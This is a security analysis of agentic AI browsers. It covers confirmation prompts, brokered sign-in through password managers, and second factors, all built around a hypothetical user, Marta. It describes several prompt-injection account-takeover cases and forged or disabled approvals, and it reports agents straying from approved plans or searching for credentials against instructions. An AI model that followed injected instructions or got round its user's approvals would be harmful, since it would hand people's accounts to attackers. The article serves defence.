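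In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid agentic browsers until better designs exist. On the project's website, last updated in April 2026, they give the milder advice to proceed with caution. They warn particularly against Claude in Chrome because it can run code in web pages, and they rate Brave, Edge and Firefox, whose agents can do less, as more secure.

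## When does asking the user stop the takeover?

If Marta asks an agent to deal with her email, the browser can't block the agent from her mailbox without making the task impossible. But it can pause the agent before a particular step and ask her whether to continue. This stops a takeover only if the question comes before the harmful step, only Marta can answer it, and she can tell from the question that something is wrong.

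### What a yes covers

Either a fixed rule or a model's judgement can trigger a request for the user's confirmation. A fixed rule, such as a list of banking sites, applies regardless of the model's judgement, but it misses any site left off the list. A model can recognise a risky step on an unlisted site, but it can also misjudge the step or be deceived about it.

A user's approval may cover one action, everything on a site, or a whole plan. Broader approval means fewer prompts, but it also lets an attacker do more without triggering another one. If Marta lets the agent do everything on her webmail site, she has approved opening a password reset message as well as a newsletter.

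Where the prompt appears matters because a hostile page can cover or imitate anything drawn inside the page, as Tóth did with autofill menus. A page can't draw over the agent's own panel, although other software in the browser may be able to influence it. A separate application, such as a bank's app on a phone, is safer still, provided the agent can't operate that too. An agent that controls the whole desktop can click a button in any window.

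| Confirmation | What triggers it | What it covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Watch Mode (retired) | The agent working on a site treated as sensitive | The agent's work on that site, while the user keeps the tab in view | The browser tab |
| Claude's "ask before acting", original panel | Fixed rule: each new request | A plan and the sites it names | The agent's panel |
| The same setting in Claude's newer panel | Fixed rule: each action | One action, or everything on the site | The agent's panel |
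| Chrome, sensitive sites | Fixed list | Opening the site | Chrome's own interface |
| Chrome, Google Password Manager | Fixed rule | Signing in to a site | Chrome's own interface |
| Chrome, purchases, messages and similar steps | Largely a model's judgement | The next step | Chrome's own interface |
| 1Password's "ask before filling" | Fixed rule, for item types the user selects | Filling an item | A prompt the page can't hide |

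Parker writes that Chrome's agent "will" ask before it opens a listed site or signs in with a saved password, but that it "will try to pause" before a purchase or a message. The first two rules are fixed, but they may never apply in the inbox route, since webmail is neither a bank nor a medical site and the user is already signed in. The prompt before sending a message is the most likely to interrupt the theft of a code, and it depends on a model.

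1Password's *Manage autofill confirmation prompts* lists two drawbacks of the prompts. Filling takes longer, and some legitimate sites block pop-up alerts, so the prompt never appears and 1Password seems to have stopped responding. That failure is safe because nothing gets filled, but someone who thinks the software is broken may well turn the prompts off.

### Watching the agent work

Watch Mode required the user to be present but not to click. When Atlas launched, Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said that the browser would alert the user on a sensitive site and that the agent would pause if the user left the tab. Willison tried it the next day on GitHub and an online bank, and Atlas kept navigating even after he switched to another application.

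That was an informal trial by one person, and OpenAI may not have counted those sites as sensitive. If so, users had no easy way of knowing where the protection applied. A user who has the tab in view also may not be following what happens in it. In Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome, code running inside Gmail's page carried out much of the attack, so a user watching the tab would have seen little of it.

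OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for an earlier product that also had Watch Mode, gives an example of the inbox route. An agent looking for a restaurant finds a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a hostile site. The page lists confirmations and Watch Mode among the defences and warns that they don't remove every risk.

According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a catalogue hosted by MIT, the agent could ask the user for feedback and in some cases carry on without an answer, though some tasks, such as checking out a shopping cart, did need the user's input. Carrying on without an answer is a weakness when a task can change who controls an account, because the agent must then treat silence as a refusal.

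Both products are no longer available. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that in the cloud browser that followed them, ChatGPT is designed to ask the user before any action that may be hard to undo or that creates a financial, legal, account or other commitment. MacStories reports that when the agent tries to sign in to a site, a second model checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing.

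Asking the user only before consequential actions works better for purchases than for account takeovers through the inbox. Requesting a password reset changes nothing by itself, because the owner can ignore the email, and opening a message commits nobody to anything. If the agent checks one action at a time, it may not ask the user until a code is about to leave the mailbox or somebody is about to set a new password.

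### A plan the agent could leave

With "ask before acting" in the Claude extension's original panel, Claude listed the steps it expected to take and the sites it expected to visit, and the user approved this plan as a whole. Claude was supposed to present a new plan for anything outside the approved one.

Zenity Labs tested this after Anthropic opened the extension to all paying customers in December 2025. The researchers asked Claude to summarise a page and approved a simple plan. Claude also visited Wikipedia, which wasn't in the plan. The detour was harmless and involved no attacker, but it showed that program code did not restrict the agent to the approved list of sites. If a model can stray from its plan by mistake, planted text may also be able to make it stray.

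Even a strictly enforced plan would share the main weakness of Chrome's origin sets, because a plan for summarising email has to include the mailbox. Zenity's account takeovers worked in "ask before acting" mode, and the attacker's program could continue from the mailbox without another step from Claude.

Anthropic has since changed the arrangement. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as of the end of August 2026, calls the setting "manually approve". In the original panel, users still approve a plan, and the guide states that Claude will use only the sites listed in that plan. The newer panel has no plan. Instead, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow everything on that website, or refuse.

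The guide also lists actions that need the user's explicit permission in every mode: changing permission settings, granting authorisations, and entering potentially sensitive information into a website. Claude may never make purchases, create accounts or follow instructions found in emails. Neither list includes requesting a password reset or reading a one-time code. Typing a code into a form probably counts as entering sensitive information, but in the Slack takeover the attacker typed the code.

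The guide doesn't specify how much of this is enforced by program code. A ban on following instructions in emails almost certainly can't be a hard limit, because it depends on the model recognising those instructions.

### Approvals the user never gave

Asking Marta for approval protects her only if the answer comes from her. In April 2026, LayerX reported a flaw, later named ClaudeBleed, that let any other extension in the same browser, even one with no special permissions, give Claude in Chrome instructions that appeared to come from Anthropic's own site. LayerX used the flaw to share a private file from Google Drive, take source code from a private GitHub repository, and send summaries of the user's latest emails to an outsider.

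Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive steps, but the rogue extension could give that confirmation itself. LayerX found that Claude didn't tie an approval to a particular action, so the extension could pass the check by repeating a general approval enough times. LayerX sells browser security and has an interest in alarming findings, but the next round of research, by another company, found that part of the weakness remained.

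Anthropic's first fix, on 6 May, added an approval step in the extension's side panel, where other extensions can't click. LayerX found that this didn't protect users who had chosen "act without asking", and that an attacker could start a session that acted without asking even for users who hadn't chosen that setting. Anthropic then limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's mail, calendar, or latest document and its comments.

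The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that the security company Manifold had found a way to start those tasks with a simulated click. The Hacker News also examined the current release and confirmed that the extension didn't check whether a person had clicked. In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but in "act without asking" mode, the task ran silently. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) summarises the researchers' complaint that the list of tasks changed "what could be asked, but not who could ask it".

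Manifold also found that the panel took its approval mode from the address used to open it, so it could start with approvals off. Anthropic closed that report as informative, saying that only the extension sets the mode this way, for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. The Hacker News also reported that outsiders had no direct way to exploit this. A warning banner appeared only after the session had begun.

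Neither problem had been patched by 14 July. In September, Borah (2026) counted "two clean patch cycles in 2026 and no reduction in exposure" in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, because patches don't change the authority the agent has while it works. Borah is right about the authority, but a patch that makes approvals harder to forge removes one way of abusing it.

ClaudeBleed let an outsider answer the prompts, while AgentForger let an outsider switch them off. AgentForger, which Zenity reported to OpenAI on 4 June 2026, affected Workspace Agents, a ChatGPT feature that lets employees build agents that use their work email, files and chat. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, one click on a crafted link could create and start an agent under the victim's account. The victim had to be signed in and to have already connected at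 least one service such as email.

The link also changed the new agent's approval settings for reading, writing and deleting to "Never ask". The agent then followed instructions from the attacker's emails every five minutes. In one test, it searched the company's Slack messages, found a database username and password, and emailed them out. In *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider*, Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury describes the result as an agent with employees' identity and access and "with the guardrails off".

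OpenAI confirmed the report within a day and fixed the flaw on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. Zenity had traced the attack to two design choices: a link could start the builder with instructions the user hadn't confirmed, and those instructions could change the approval settings. The fix, as The Decoder describes it, deals with the link. It's unclear from that description whether text that reaches the builder in some other way could still turn approvals off.

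### Who may answer a prompt

These cases show that the agent, web pages, other extensions and links must not be able to answer a prompt or change its settings. Anthropic states this design rule in words by requiring explicit permission for changes to permission settings, and the simulated click shows why code has to enforce it.

LayerX recommends tying each approval to a specific action and making it valid only once. Marta's approval of "archive this newsletter" then wouldn't authorize anything else. If the agent changed the action after she clicked, the browser would have to ask again.

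The description in the prompt needs the same protection as its button. LayerX changed the labels on a page so that a file-sharing button appeared to do something harmless, and Claude clicked it. An agent deceived this way would also misdescribe the step to the user, who would approve it in good faith. The browser can avoid this by building the prompt from information it obtains independently, such as the site's real address and the page the form belongs to.

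In the second attack on 1Password, the form required the current password, and the agent had the extension fill it in. Under the rule, 1Password would have needed an answer that the agent couldn't supply. 1Password's confirmation prompts meet half of this requirement because websites can't hide them. The agent must also be unable to click them, which Agentic Mode is meant to ensure. 1Password for Claude also has its own approval prompt.

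### Approval fatigue

Even when only Marta can answer a prompt, whether it stops the takeover depends on her response. Zenity Labs warns, without offering measurements, that "ask before acting" can quickly cause approval fatigue and tempt people to switch to the mode without prompts. Willison calls leaving such decisions to users "an unfair burden to place on almost any user".

If an agent asks Marta for approval 50 times a day and an attacker reaches her once a year, she sees 18,250 prompts that year, of which one is hostile. She learns from the others that clicking yes is correct.

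Let r be the chance that she reads a given prompt, and d the chance that she spots the attack if she does. Then

P(she stops it) = r × d.

A user who reads a clear prompt might stop the attack 80% of the time (all figures here are invented). If prompts are rare and she reads nine in ten, she stops 72% of attacks, but if they are constant and she reads one in ten, she stops only 8%. Adding prompts can therefore make her less safe, unless the new ones cover steps the old ones missed.

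Attackers can also exploit tiredness directly. Many companies let employees approve a sign-in by tapping a notification on their phone. In push-notification bombing, an attacker who already has the password triggers one notification after another until the employee taps yes by mistake or to make them stop. If each request has an independent 5% chance of success (again invented), twenty of them have a

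1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

chance. A common remedy makes the employee type a number shown on the sign-in screen. A person who isn't signing in has no such screen in front of them, so a careless tap achieves nothing.

A compromised agent could wear its user down in much the same way. In Claude's automatic mode, a classifier blocks actions it labels unsafe, but after repeated blocks Claude goes back to asking the user about each step. Chrome's planner can likewise return control to the user after repeated rejections. Involving a person makes sense at that point, but a persistent attack then turns the classifier's refusals into questions for Marta. The browser should tell her that it has already blocked this step several times, and it should end the task if she refuses too.

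Anthropic addresses fatigue by asking users less often. In the newer panel, automatic approval is the default, so the classifier does most of the checking. Anthropic's results suggest that the content probes would not be enough alone. On the older Opus 4.5, they lowered the success rate of attacks only from 17.6% to 16.7%. With both the probes and the classifier, the newer models resisted nearly every attack, though 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic judged low-severity.

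The tests don't compare the classifier with a person approving the same actions by hand, so they can't show which catches more. A classifier doesn't get tired by the fiftieth prompt, but Marta knows whether she has just requested a code on her phone. Anthropic advises users to stay close, or to consider returning to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

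A browsing agent can reasonably handle ordinary clicks on its own and ask the user only before the few steps that can change who controls an account. Most people rarely take those steps, so a fixed rule that the agent must always ask first would add few interruptions.

### A reset nobody asked for

Suppose Marta asks for a summary of her latest emails, and planted text in one of them sends the agent to X to reset her password. A vague prompt might read:

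> The agent wants to continue on x.com. Allow?

Marta has no reason to refuse. Several of her emails are notifications from X, and following one of them up seems a reasonable part of summarising. A better prompt would name the account, the action, its effect and the mismatch with her request:

> You asked: "Summarise my latest emails." The agent is about to request a password reset for your X account, @marta. Anyone who gets the code can choose a new password, and your current password will then stop working. Summarising your emails does not require a password reset. Do you want to stop the agent or allow this one reset?

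OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser tells users to check the website, the intended recipient, any account changes and the proposed action before they confirm. The second prompt shows Marta this information, so she doesn't have to remember to look for it.

The browser can write most of the text without a model. It can copy Marta's request word for word, take the site from the real address, and use a standard sentence to explain what a reset does. Recognising a reset page is harder, though a list of such pages at the largest sites would be a start. The browser may need a model to write the sentence about the mismatch, but Marta can see the mismatch herself once her request appears above the proposed action.

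The prompt's timing is still a problem because it appears only if the agent starts the reset in Marta's browser through an action the browser checks. In Zenity's takeover of an X account, the attacker's program started the reset, so a prompt tied to the agent's clicks might never have appeared. In the Slack variant, the request for a code came from another computer.

The browser could instead ask when the agent opens a message containing a code, but Marta asked the agent to open messages. Its actions visibly depart from her request only when it tries to send the code somewhere or enter it in a form. A prompt at that step should name the destination: "The agent is about to send a sign-in code from Slack to an address you have never written to." If a program running inside the page sends the code out, even that prompt may come too late, and only a restriction on running such programs would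 help.

### When the user did ask for a reset

Now suppose that Marta has forgotten her X password and tells the agent to reset it. The account, the action and the effect all match her request, so a classifier has no grounds to flag the reset, and Marta will approve a prompt she was expecting. This makes an attack easier, because the planted text only has to change how the reset ends, not get the agent to start one.

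The agent might send the code to the attacker, set a password the attacker supplied, or use the open session to change the account's email address. If the prompt were only "Reset the password for @marta?", a user who wanted the reset would approve it in all three cases. The approval therefore has to specify that it covers one reset of one account and that the code may be entered only in X's own form. An "Allow everything on this website" button would be too broad, since it could also permit the change of email address.

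An attacker could also request a reset for another of Marta's accounts so that two codes arrive together. Her permission for X shouldn't let the agent read or enter the other code. The browser can check which site she gave permission for, but matching a code to a site requires recognising the sender correctly.

The safest option is for the agent to stop and let Marta type the new password. Chrome's design already allows this, since the agent may ask the user to complete a sensitive step. ChatGPT agent similarly asked the user to take over the browser at sign-in, and took no screenshots until the user handed control back. Typing the password would take Marta a few seconds, on a task she probably does a few times a year, and an attacker could not use planted text to choose it for her.

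## Can an agent sign in without ever seeing the password or the code?

Marta rarely resets a password, so typing a new one herself takes little effort. She has to sign in far more often, because sessions expire, and an agent that stops at every sign-in page leaves much of the work to her. If she pasted the password into the chat, it would enter the model's context and probably stay in the conversation history. Someone who took over her Claude.ai account, as Zenity did in its tests, could read it there.

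In brokered sign-in, a password manager fills the secret into the page, and the agent learns only whether the sign-in worked. 1Password has published a detailed description of its version, 1Password for Claude, which launched on 16 July 2026. It needs a Mac with the desktop apps and browser extensions from both 1Password and Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* lists it as a beta for paying customers.

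### One sign-in from start to finish

Suppose Marta asks Claude to check an order at the shop, where her session has expired. She paired the Claude app with the 1Password app some weeks ago. Before she confirmed the pairing, 1Password used the Mac's code-signing system, which identifies a program's publisher, to check that the request came from Anthropic's genuine app and that this app was on its list of trusted partners. So another program on her computer can't get access to 1Password by calling itself Claude.

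Pairing alone gives Claude no logins. Each time Claude starts a new run of the agent, its app gives 1Password an identifier for that run, and 1Password creates cryptographic keys tied to it. Any extension in the browser might try to connect, so 1Password rejects later requests that don't include proof that the sender holds those keys. A login that Marta approves for one run is not available in any other. The keys would not have stopped ClaudeBleed, in which a rogue extension sent its instructions through Claude itself, so protection against such an attack depends on Marta's approval.

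At the sign-in page, Claude requests a login for the shop's address and can attach a short reason. 1Password treats the whole request as untrusted. It uses the request to search the vault and displays it as plain text, so the request can't add a fake button to the prompt or release anything by itself. Planted text could still lead Claude to give a false reason. The login names in the prompt are the part worth reading, because they come from the vault.

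The prompt appears in the 1Password desktop app, with the matching logins already selected. Marta can choose another, add more or refuse. She approves with her fingerprint, which an agent can't supply even if it controls the mouse. The app then encrypts the login and passes it to the browser extension through a relay that runs on the same computer and can't read the login. The extension keeps the login encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk.

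Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in the form. This matters because Claude in Chrome was one of the agents that read the characters behind a password field's dots in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests. The extension checks the page's address as usual, then enters the username and password, along with the authenticator code if the site requires one. It submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it didn't, the extension clears the fields before Claude starts reading the page again.

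Claude can see the login's title, username and saved websites, but not the password or the code. The extension discards the login when Claude signals that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first. 1Password records each release in the account's usage history, so Marta can check what she approved.

How often Marta has to approve access is less clear. Anthropic describes approval per task, while ITPro's *1Password teams up with Anthropic to give Claude access to your credentials* describes access to a set of approved items for one session. A CNET reviewer cited in The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* mentions biometric authentication for each login. According to 1Password, approved items stay available until the agent's session ends. If Marta leaves one task running all day, Claude can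 presumably use her morning approval to sign in to the shop again that afternoon.

### Why the extension hides its menus

The desktop prompt would achieve little if the agent could still get the extension to fill a password with one click, as Comet did in the PerplexedBrowser attack.

Agentic Mode sets a hard limit on this by hiding the extension's menus from the agent. The agent can get a login only by requesting it, and the request goes to Marta. *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) adds that the mode works even for people who have never set up the integration. This is useful because they have no other prompt to stop the agent.

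The mode inconveniences people who work alongside the agent. 1Password warns in its set-up instructions that while Claude controls the browser, users can't interact with the extension or use it to sign in to other websites until they close Claude's group of tabs. But in its security description, 1Password says the mode affects only the agent's own tab. If the set-up instructions are accurate, a long task leaves Marta without her password manager in that browser, and she may be tempted to turn the protection off.

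### Who ends up holding the secret

A password has to reach the website, so some program must hold it in readable form, at least briefly. Products advertised as hiding passwords from agents differ in which program holds the readable password and whose computer that program runs on.

*Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Wang, 2025) introduced 1Password's first broker, Secure Agentic Autofill, on 8 October 2025, in partnership with Browserbase, which runs remote browsers for AI agents on its own computers. The remote browser contains a copy of the 1Password extension. When the agent needs to sign in, the user approves on a phone or computer, and the user's 1Password app sends the login through an encrypted channel to the extension, which fills the form. The app and the extension exchange new keys after every fill, so someone who steals the current keys can't decrypt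 logins sent earlier.

Nobody can read the login on its way to the browser, but that browser runs on Browserbase's computers. The password must be readable there when the extension fills it in, so the user depends on Browserbase to keep the browser secure. With 1Password for Claude, the password becomes readable on Marta's Mac instead. 1Password also notes that Browserbase may be able to tell that a matching login exists even when the user refuses the request. An agent could use this to learn which sites a person has accounts with, though each attempt would trigger a prompt.

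A July 2026 copy of 1Password's documentation still listed the Browserbase integration as early access, and it listed detailed audit logs as a future feature. SiliconANGLE's *1Password tackles AI credential risks with new Secure Agentic Autofill integration* (2025) had listed those logs among the features at launch.

In Chrome, the browser acts as the broker through Google Password Manager, with the user's permission, as Parker described. Google has since documented a settings list called "Gemini can sign in for you", which shows the sites that Gemini may sign in to automatically. Each permission stays on the list until the user deletes it. This spares people repeated prompts and approval fatigue, but planted text could get the agent to sign in to a listed site without asking the user again. Chrome would have to rely on its other limits on where the agent may go to prevent that.

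According to The Next Web, 1Password claims its July launch was the first browser integration to let an agent use credentials without direct access to them. Google had described much the same arrangement seven months earlier.

Bitwarden, another password manager, took a different approach in March 2026 with its Agent Access SDK, a toolkit for developers. Bitwarden's *Stop giving AI agents the keys to everything* explains that the agent sends an encrypted request for one credential, and the user approves it in a command-line program. That program then starts another program and passes it the credential as an environment variable, a named value that the new program can read at any time while it runs.

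Whether the model sees the secret depends on what the new program does. If it is a short script that signs in to a server and returns a report, the model needs only the report. But if the agent can run commands inside the program, it can print the environment variable holding the password, which then enters the model's context. Bitwarden's *Shadow AI agents are already in your organization* warns that agents that need a credential will search configuration files, chat histories and password managers, even after being told to leave a file alone. Such an agent could also search its own environment. 1Password's documentation lists environment variables among the unencrypted methods that its autofill replaces. 1Password competes with Bitwarden, but its concern is reasonable.

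Bitwarden calls this release of the toolkit a very early alpha and tells testers to use sample data. In September 2026 it still listed a browser extension and an integration with Browserbase as coming. It describes the extension as a tool for setting up connections, approving requests and keeping logs, and does not mention filling in web pages. For programs that call online services directly, Bitwarden already comes much closer to brokered sign-in by working with OneCLI, a gateway that intercepts the agent's requests and fetches the access key from the vault, so the agent never holds it.

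Bitwarden also offers a program that runs on the user's computer and lets an AI assistant retrieve, generate and manage credentials itself, according to Help Net Security's *Bitwarden MCP server equips AI systems with controlled access to credential workflows*. A password that the assistant retrieves this way presumably enters the model's context, even though Bitwarden encrypts the vault.

| Method | Where the secret becomes readable | What one approval covers | State in the second half of 2026 |
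|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password for Claude | The user's own browser | The selected logins, for one agent session of up to nine hours | Beta, Mac only |
| Agentic Autofill with Browserbase | A browser on Browserbase's computers | One fill | Early access |
| Google Password Manager in Chrome | The user's own browser | One site, until the user removes it | Part of Chrome's gradual release of auto browse |
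| Bitwarden's Agent Access SDK | A program that receives it as an environment variable | One credential for one request | Early alpha, for testing only |

On 22 October 2026 1Password (2026) announced 1Password for Agents, which is meant to extend its method to other companies' agents, including Meta's Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT Work, Grok Bot and Anthropic's Claude Duet. At launch only the Muse and Grok Bot connections were rolling out, and users of other agents could join a waiting list. Perplexity, another partner, is still working on an integration, so users of its Comet browser, the one in Zenity's vault attack, cannot yet rely on one. 1Password cautions that how often users must approve access may vary by agent.

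### What stays out of the model's reach

If a password or code never enters Claude's context, planted text can't make Claude repeat it, and it won't turn up in a chat history or on the AI company's servers. With a broker, the user also doesn't need to paste credentials into the agent. Wang argues that people do this to keep a task from stalling, and that it leaves copies scattered across prompts and logs, where they are hard to withdraw.

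The broker also restores the phishing defence that an agent loses when it has direct access to a vault. It would have filled in nothing on the fake sign-in page in 1Password's benchmark.

These protections cover the password, which an attacker may not need. Once the shop accepts the sign-in, Claude is in an ordinary logged-in session, and 1Password leaves it to the agent's maker to control what Claude does there. Text planted in a product review could still get Claude to change Marta's delivery address.

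Some shops ask for the password again before a more serious change, such as a new email address. The agent may still be able to use the login Marta approved, and the settings page has the same web address as the sign-in page. 1Password describes the feature as a way to sign in and doesn't explain how it treats other forms that ask for the current password. If the extension fills those too, Marta's approval of a sign-in would also satisfy the check meant to protect her account from someone who is already signed in.

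1Password also accepts the risk that any script running on the page can read a login once 1Password submits it. Those scripts are normally the shop's own, but Zenity got Claude in Chrome to run an attacker's program inside Gmail's page. If the same method worked on a sign-in page before 1Password filled the form, the program could read the password even if Claude never saw it. Nobody appears to have published a test of this, and Anthropic has added safeguards to Claude in Chrome since Zenity's research. The Next Web concluded at launch that it remained to be seen whether 1Password's approach would hold up against prompt injection.

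### The inbox leads around the broker

Suppose Marta refuses Claude's request for her shop login. 1Password doesn't release the password, but the sign-in page still has a "forgot password" link. If Claude can open her mailbox, it can reset the password by email. The password saved in Marta's vault then stops working, and her usage history shows no release because the reset didn't go through 1Password.

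The broker also doesn't handle sign-ins that use email from the start. 1Password for Claude fills usernames, passwords and the authenticator codes saved with them. It doesn't supply emailed codes, and when a site sends a magic link, there is no password to fill. It doesn't yet support passkeys, and signing in through another company, such as Google, may not work as intended. When Claude reaches a page that requires an emailed code, Marta has to fetch it or let the agent into her inbox. Granting inbox access may be convenient, even for someone who adopted the broker to keep secrets from the agent.

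She could even give the agent access to her inbox through the broker. If Claude asks for her webmail login to find a delivery notice, the prompt looks much the same as the one for the shop, but approving it with her fingerprint gives the agent a way into every account that resets by email. 1Password is well placed to warn her because many of the usernames in a vault are email addresses. The prompt could show, for example, that forty other logins use this address and that anyone who can read the mailbox may be able to reset them.

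### Two factors, one fingerprint

Cohen and Culea describe a business owner who asks Claude for a revenue summary from Stripe, a payments company. 1Password supplies both the password and the one-time code, and the owner gets the answer "without going through MFA". They present this as a convenience, but a security team might see it as a weakness, because multi-factor authentication requires two separate proofs and here one touch of a sensor releases both.

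In 1Password's defence, the owner had already put the two factors in one place by saving the authenticator key in the vault, and the broker only fills in what the extension could already fill. Approval also requires both the owner's computer, with the vault on it, and the owner's fingerprint. A criminal who bought the Stripe password from a leaked database has neither, and still can't sign in without the code.

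This addresses the worry about strangers better than the worry about deception. Suppose planted text leads Claude to request a login that the task doesn't need, and the owner wrongly approves 5% of such requests. If the code were on a separate phone, the owner would have to fetch it and type it in, and might reconsider half the time. The attack would then succeed in 2.5% of cases. These figures are invented, and the real gain may well be smaller, because a person who believes the request will probably fetch the code too.

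Keeping the authenticator key outside the vault matters more if an attacker can take over the whole vault, as Zenity did. One approval is probably enough for a shop account, but the extra interruption seems worthwhile for a mailbox that can be used to reset the user's other accounts.

### When software changes the password

Some software has good reasons to operate password-change pages. Leaked passwords should be replaced quickly, but people are slow to do it. Help Net Security's *Bitwarden advances passkeys and credential risk controls* quotes a Bitwarden report which found that businesses took an average of nine days to resolve credential problems. To address this, Bitwarden directs employees to the page on each site where they can change the password themselves.

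Google's *Optimizations for Automated Password Change* describes how Chrome can change a password for the user. When a user signs in to a supported site with a password that has appeared in a public data breach, Google Password Manager may offer to replace it. If the user accepts, Chrome finds the site's password-change form, fills it in with a strong new password in the background, and saves that password to the user's Google account. The user can cancel during the process. Sites can help by redirecting a standard address to their password-change form and by labelling the old and new password fields in the page's code.

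Android Central's *Google just made its password manager way more useful* covered an earlier version of this feature for Android phones, which used Duplex, Google's automation technology. According to Google's *Automated password change*, the current version works for adults in the United States who have Chrome's sync turned on, and only on a limited number of English-language sites. It uses generative AI, and Google processes the address, title and content of the page. Company administrators can turn it off.

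A wider version is in testing. Android Authority's *Chrome could soon let Gemini auto-fix your bad passwords* (August 2026) reported on a hidden option in Canary, Chrome's experimental edition, that lets Gemini replace weak and reused passwords as well as leaked ones. When the reporter tried it, Chrome got stuck while signing in and then displayed an error.

A failure at that stage is harmless. It would be worse if a site accepted the new password and Chrome then failed to save it, because the owner would be locked out and have to use the reset email.

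Chrome's feature follows nearly the same steps as Zenity's takeover of a 1Password account. But Chrome's feature starts with a breach notice and the user's consent, whereas Zenity's takeover started with a stranger's calendar invitation. Chrome also generates the new password and stores it where the owner can use it, while Zenity's agent set a password the attacker had chosen.

Banning all software from password forms would therefore block useful password changes as well as the attack. A narrower rule would let software change a password only when the password manager generates the new one and saves it in the owner's vault. The browser or password manager would have to enforce this rule, because the site's server receives a completed form either way.

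## Which second factors and recovery procedures hold when the agent is inside the browser?

A site can't easily tell whether Marta or her agent filled in a form, but it can ask for proof the agent can't supply. Most second factors protect her from a stranger at another computer. A browsing agent works at her own computer, so whether a factor stops it depends on where the proof appears and whether using it takes a physical act.

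### Nine factors compared

The table assumes that the agent works in Marta's everyday browser, where her webmail is open, and can't control other programs. The last column also assumes that her password manager's extension is unlocked and the agent can use it.

| Factor | Can the agent reach it? | What must a person do? | If the extension is unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed code | Yes | Nothing | No change |
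| Magic link | Yes | Nothing | No change |
| Text message | Not on the phone, but yes if messages also appear on a web page the agent can open | Read the code and type it in, or nothing if the agent can read it | No change |
| Authenticator code in the vault | Only through the password manager | Nothing, once the vault is open | The extension fills in the code, or the agent reads it in the web vault |
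| Authenticator code on a phone | No | Read the code and type it in | No change |
| Push approval | No | Tap, or type a number from the sign-in page | No change |
| Synced passkey | It can start the sign-in but can't read the key | Give a fingerprint, face or PIN, or only click, depending on the product | In several products a click may be enough |
| Hardware key | It can start the sign-in but can't read the key | Touch the key, and often enter a PIN | No change |
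| Stored recovery codes | Yes in a mailbox or online document, no on paper | Nothing, or fetch the paper | The agent can read codes saved in the vault |

The agent can't read a code texted to Marta's phone unless her messages are also copied to her computer. NIST, the US standards institute, writes its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for the government's online services. The guidelines still count a text message as a separate channel when it arrives on the device used to sign in, provided the device doesn't leak information between the channels without the user's participation. An agent that can read the message and type into the sign-in page breaks that condition.

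Push approval also protects less than it seems to when the agent is inside the browser. NIST no longer accepts prompts that only ask the user to compare two numbers and approve, because people approve them just to make the prompts stop. The user must instead carry a number from one screen to the other, and choosing it from a short list doesn't count, since a guess might be right. This stops a stranger's request, but if Marta's own agent starts the sign-in, the number appears on her screen and she can enter it.

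The agent needs Marta's help to get an authenticator code from her phone. If it asks for the code in the chat and she types it there, planted text can make the agent send it to an attacker. A passkey or hardware key gives the agent nothing to forward, because each signature answers one challenge from one site. If Marta approves a sign-in by mistake, the session normally opens in her browser, not the attacker's. The exception is a page already running the attacker's code. 1Password's clickjacking advisory notes that such a page could obtain a single signature, good for one sign-in, but never the key.

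### Does a synced passkey need a fresh fingerprint?

A synced passkey is a passkey that a password manager copies to all of the user's devices. Whether the passkey stops an agent depends on what the password manager requires the user to do at each sign-in, which varies by product.

The passkey standard distinguishes user presence, which means somebody interacted with the device, from user verification, which means the device checked who that person was by fingerprint, face, PIN or password. The response to the site includes a flag for each. According to web.dev, Google's site for web developers, a site can set verification to "required", "preferred" (the default) or "discouraged". "Preferred" lets the device skip the check if no method is available.

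On a Mac with a fingerprint sensor, Apple tells the user to sign in by placing a finger on it. An Apple engineer wrote in a 2023 reply on WebKit Bugzilla, the bug tracker for Safari's engine, that Macs without a sensor ask for a password only if the site has set verification to "required". Otherwise a click is enough, though web.dev's account suggests that the click is on a system prompt, which an agent confined to web pages can't reach.

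Google's *Manage passkeys in Chrome* is not quite consistent about when Chrome asks for confirmation. It first says that Chrome will request the user's Google Password Manager PIN every time they sign in with a saved passkey, but later says only that Chrome "may require additional confirmation" by PIN, desktop password or fingerprint. Users can probably expect a check at most sign-ins, but the page doesn't guarantee one.

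Third-party browser extensions are the weak point. According to passkeys.dev's *Known Issues* list, last updated on 9 April 2026, the extensions from 1Password, Bitwarden, KeePassXC, Okta Personal and Proton Pass don't check the user when a site requires verification, but still set the flag indicating that they did. 1Password's native app does check the user. Web.dev advises that a server can treat the flags as genuine if the signature is valid, but a valid signature only shows that nobody altered the flags on their way to the server, not that the password manager checked the user.

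While 1Password's extension is unlocked, signing in with a passkey takes only a click. Earlier versions didn't require even that, according to michaelyork, a customer on the company's forum, in *Passkeys now require interactive click instead of automatically "filling"*. Another customer objected in *Option to Always Require Biometrics for Passkeys?* (2023) that anyone controlling the computer remotely could sign in while the extension was unlocked. The post is about human intruders, but a browsing agent is in much the same position. By default, the owner may have last proved their identity hours earlier, when they unlocked the vault.

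An agent that can click the extension's menu can presumably sign in with a passkey, although nobody appears to have published a test. 1Password's Agentic Mode hides the menu from compatible agents. The brokered sign-in for Claude doesn't support passkeys, so Marta has to complete passkey sign-ins herself.

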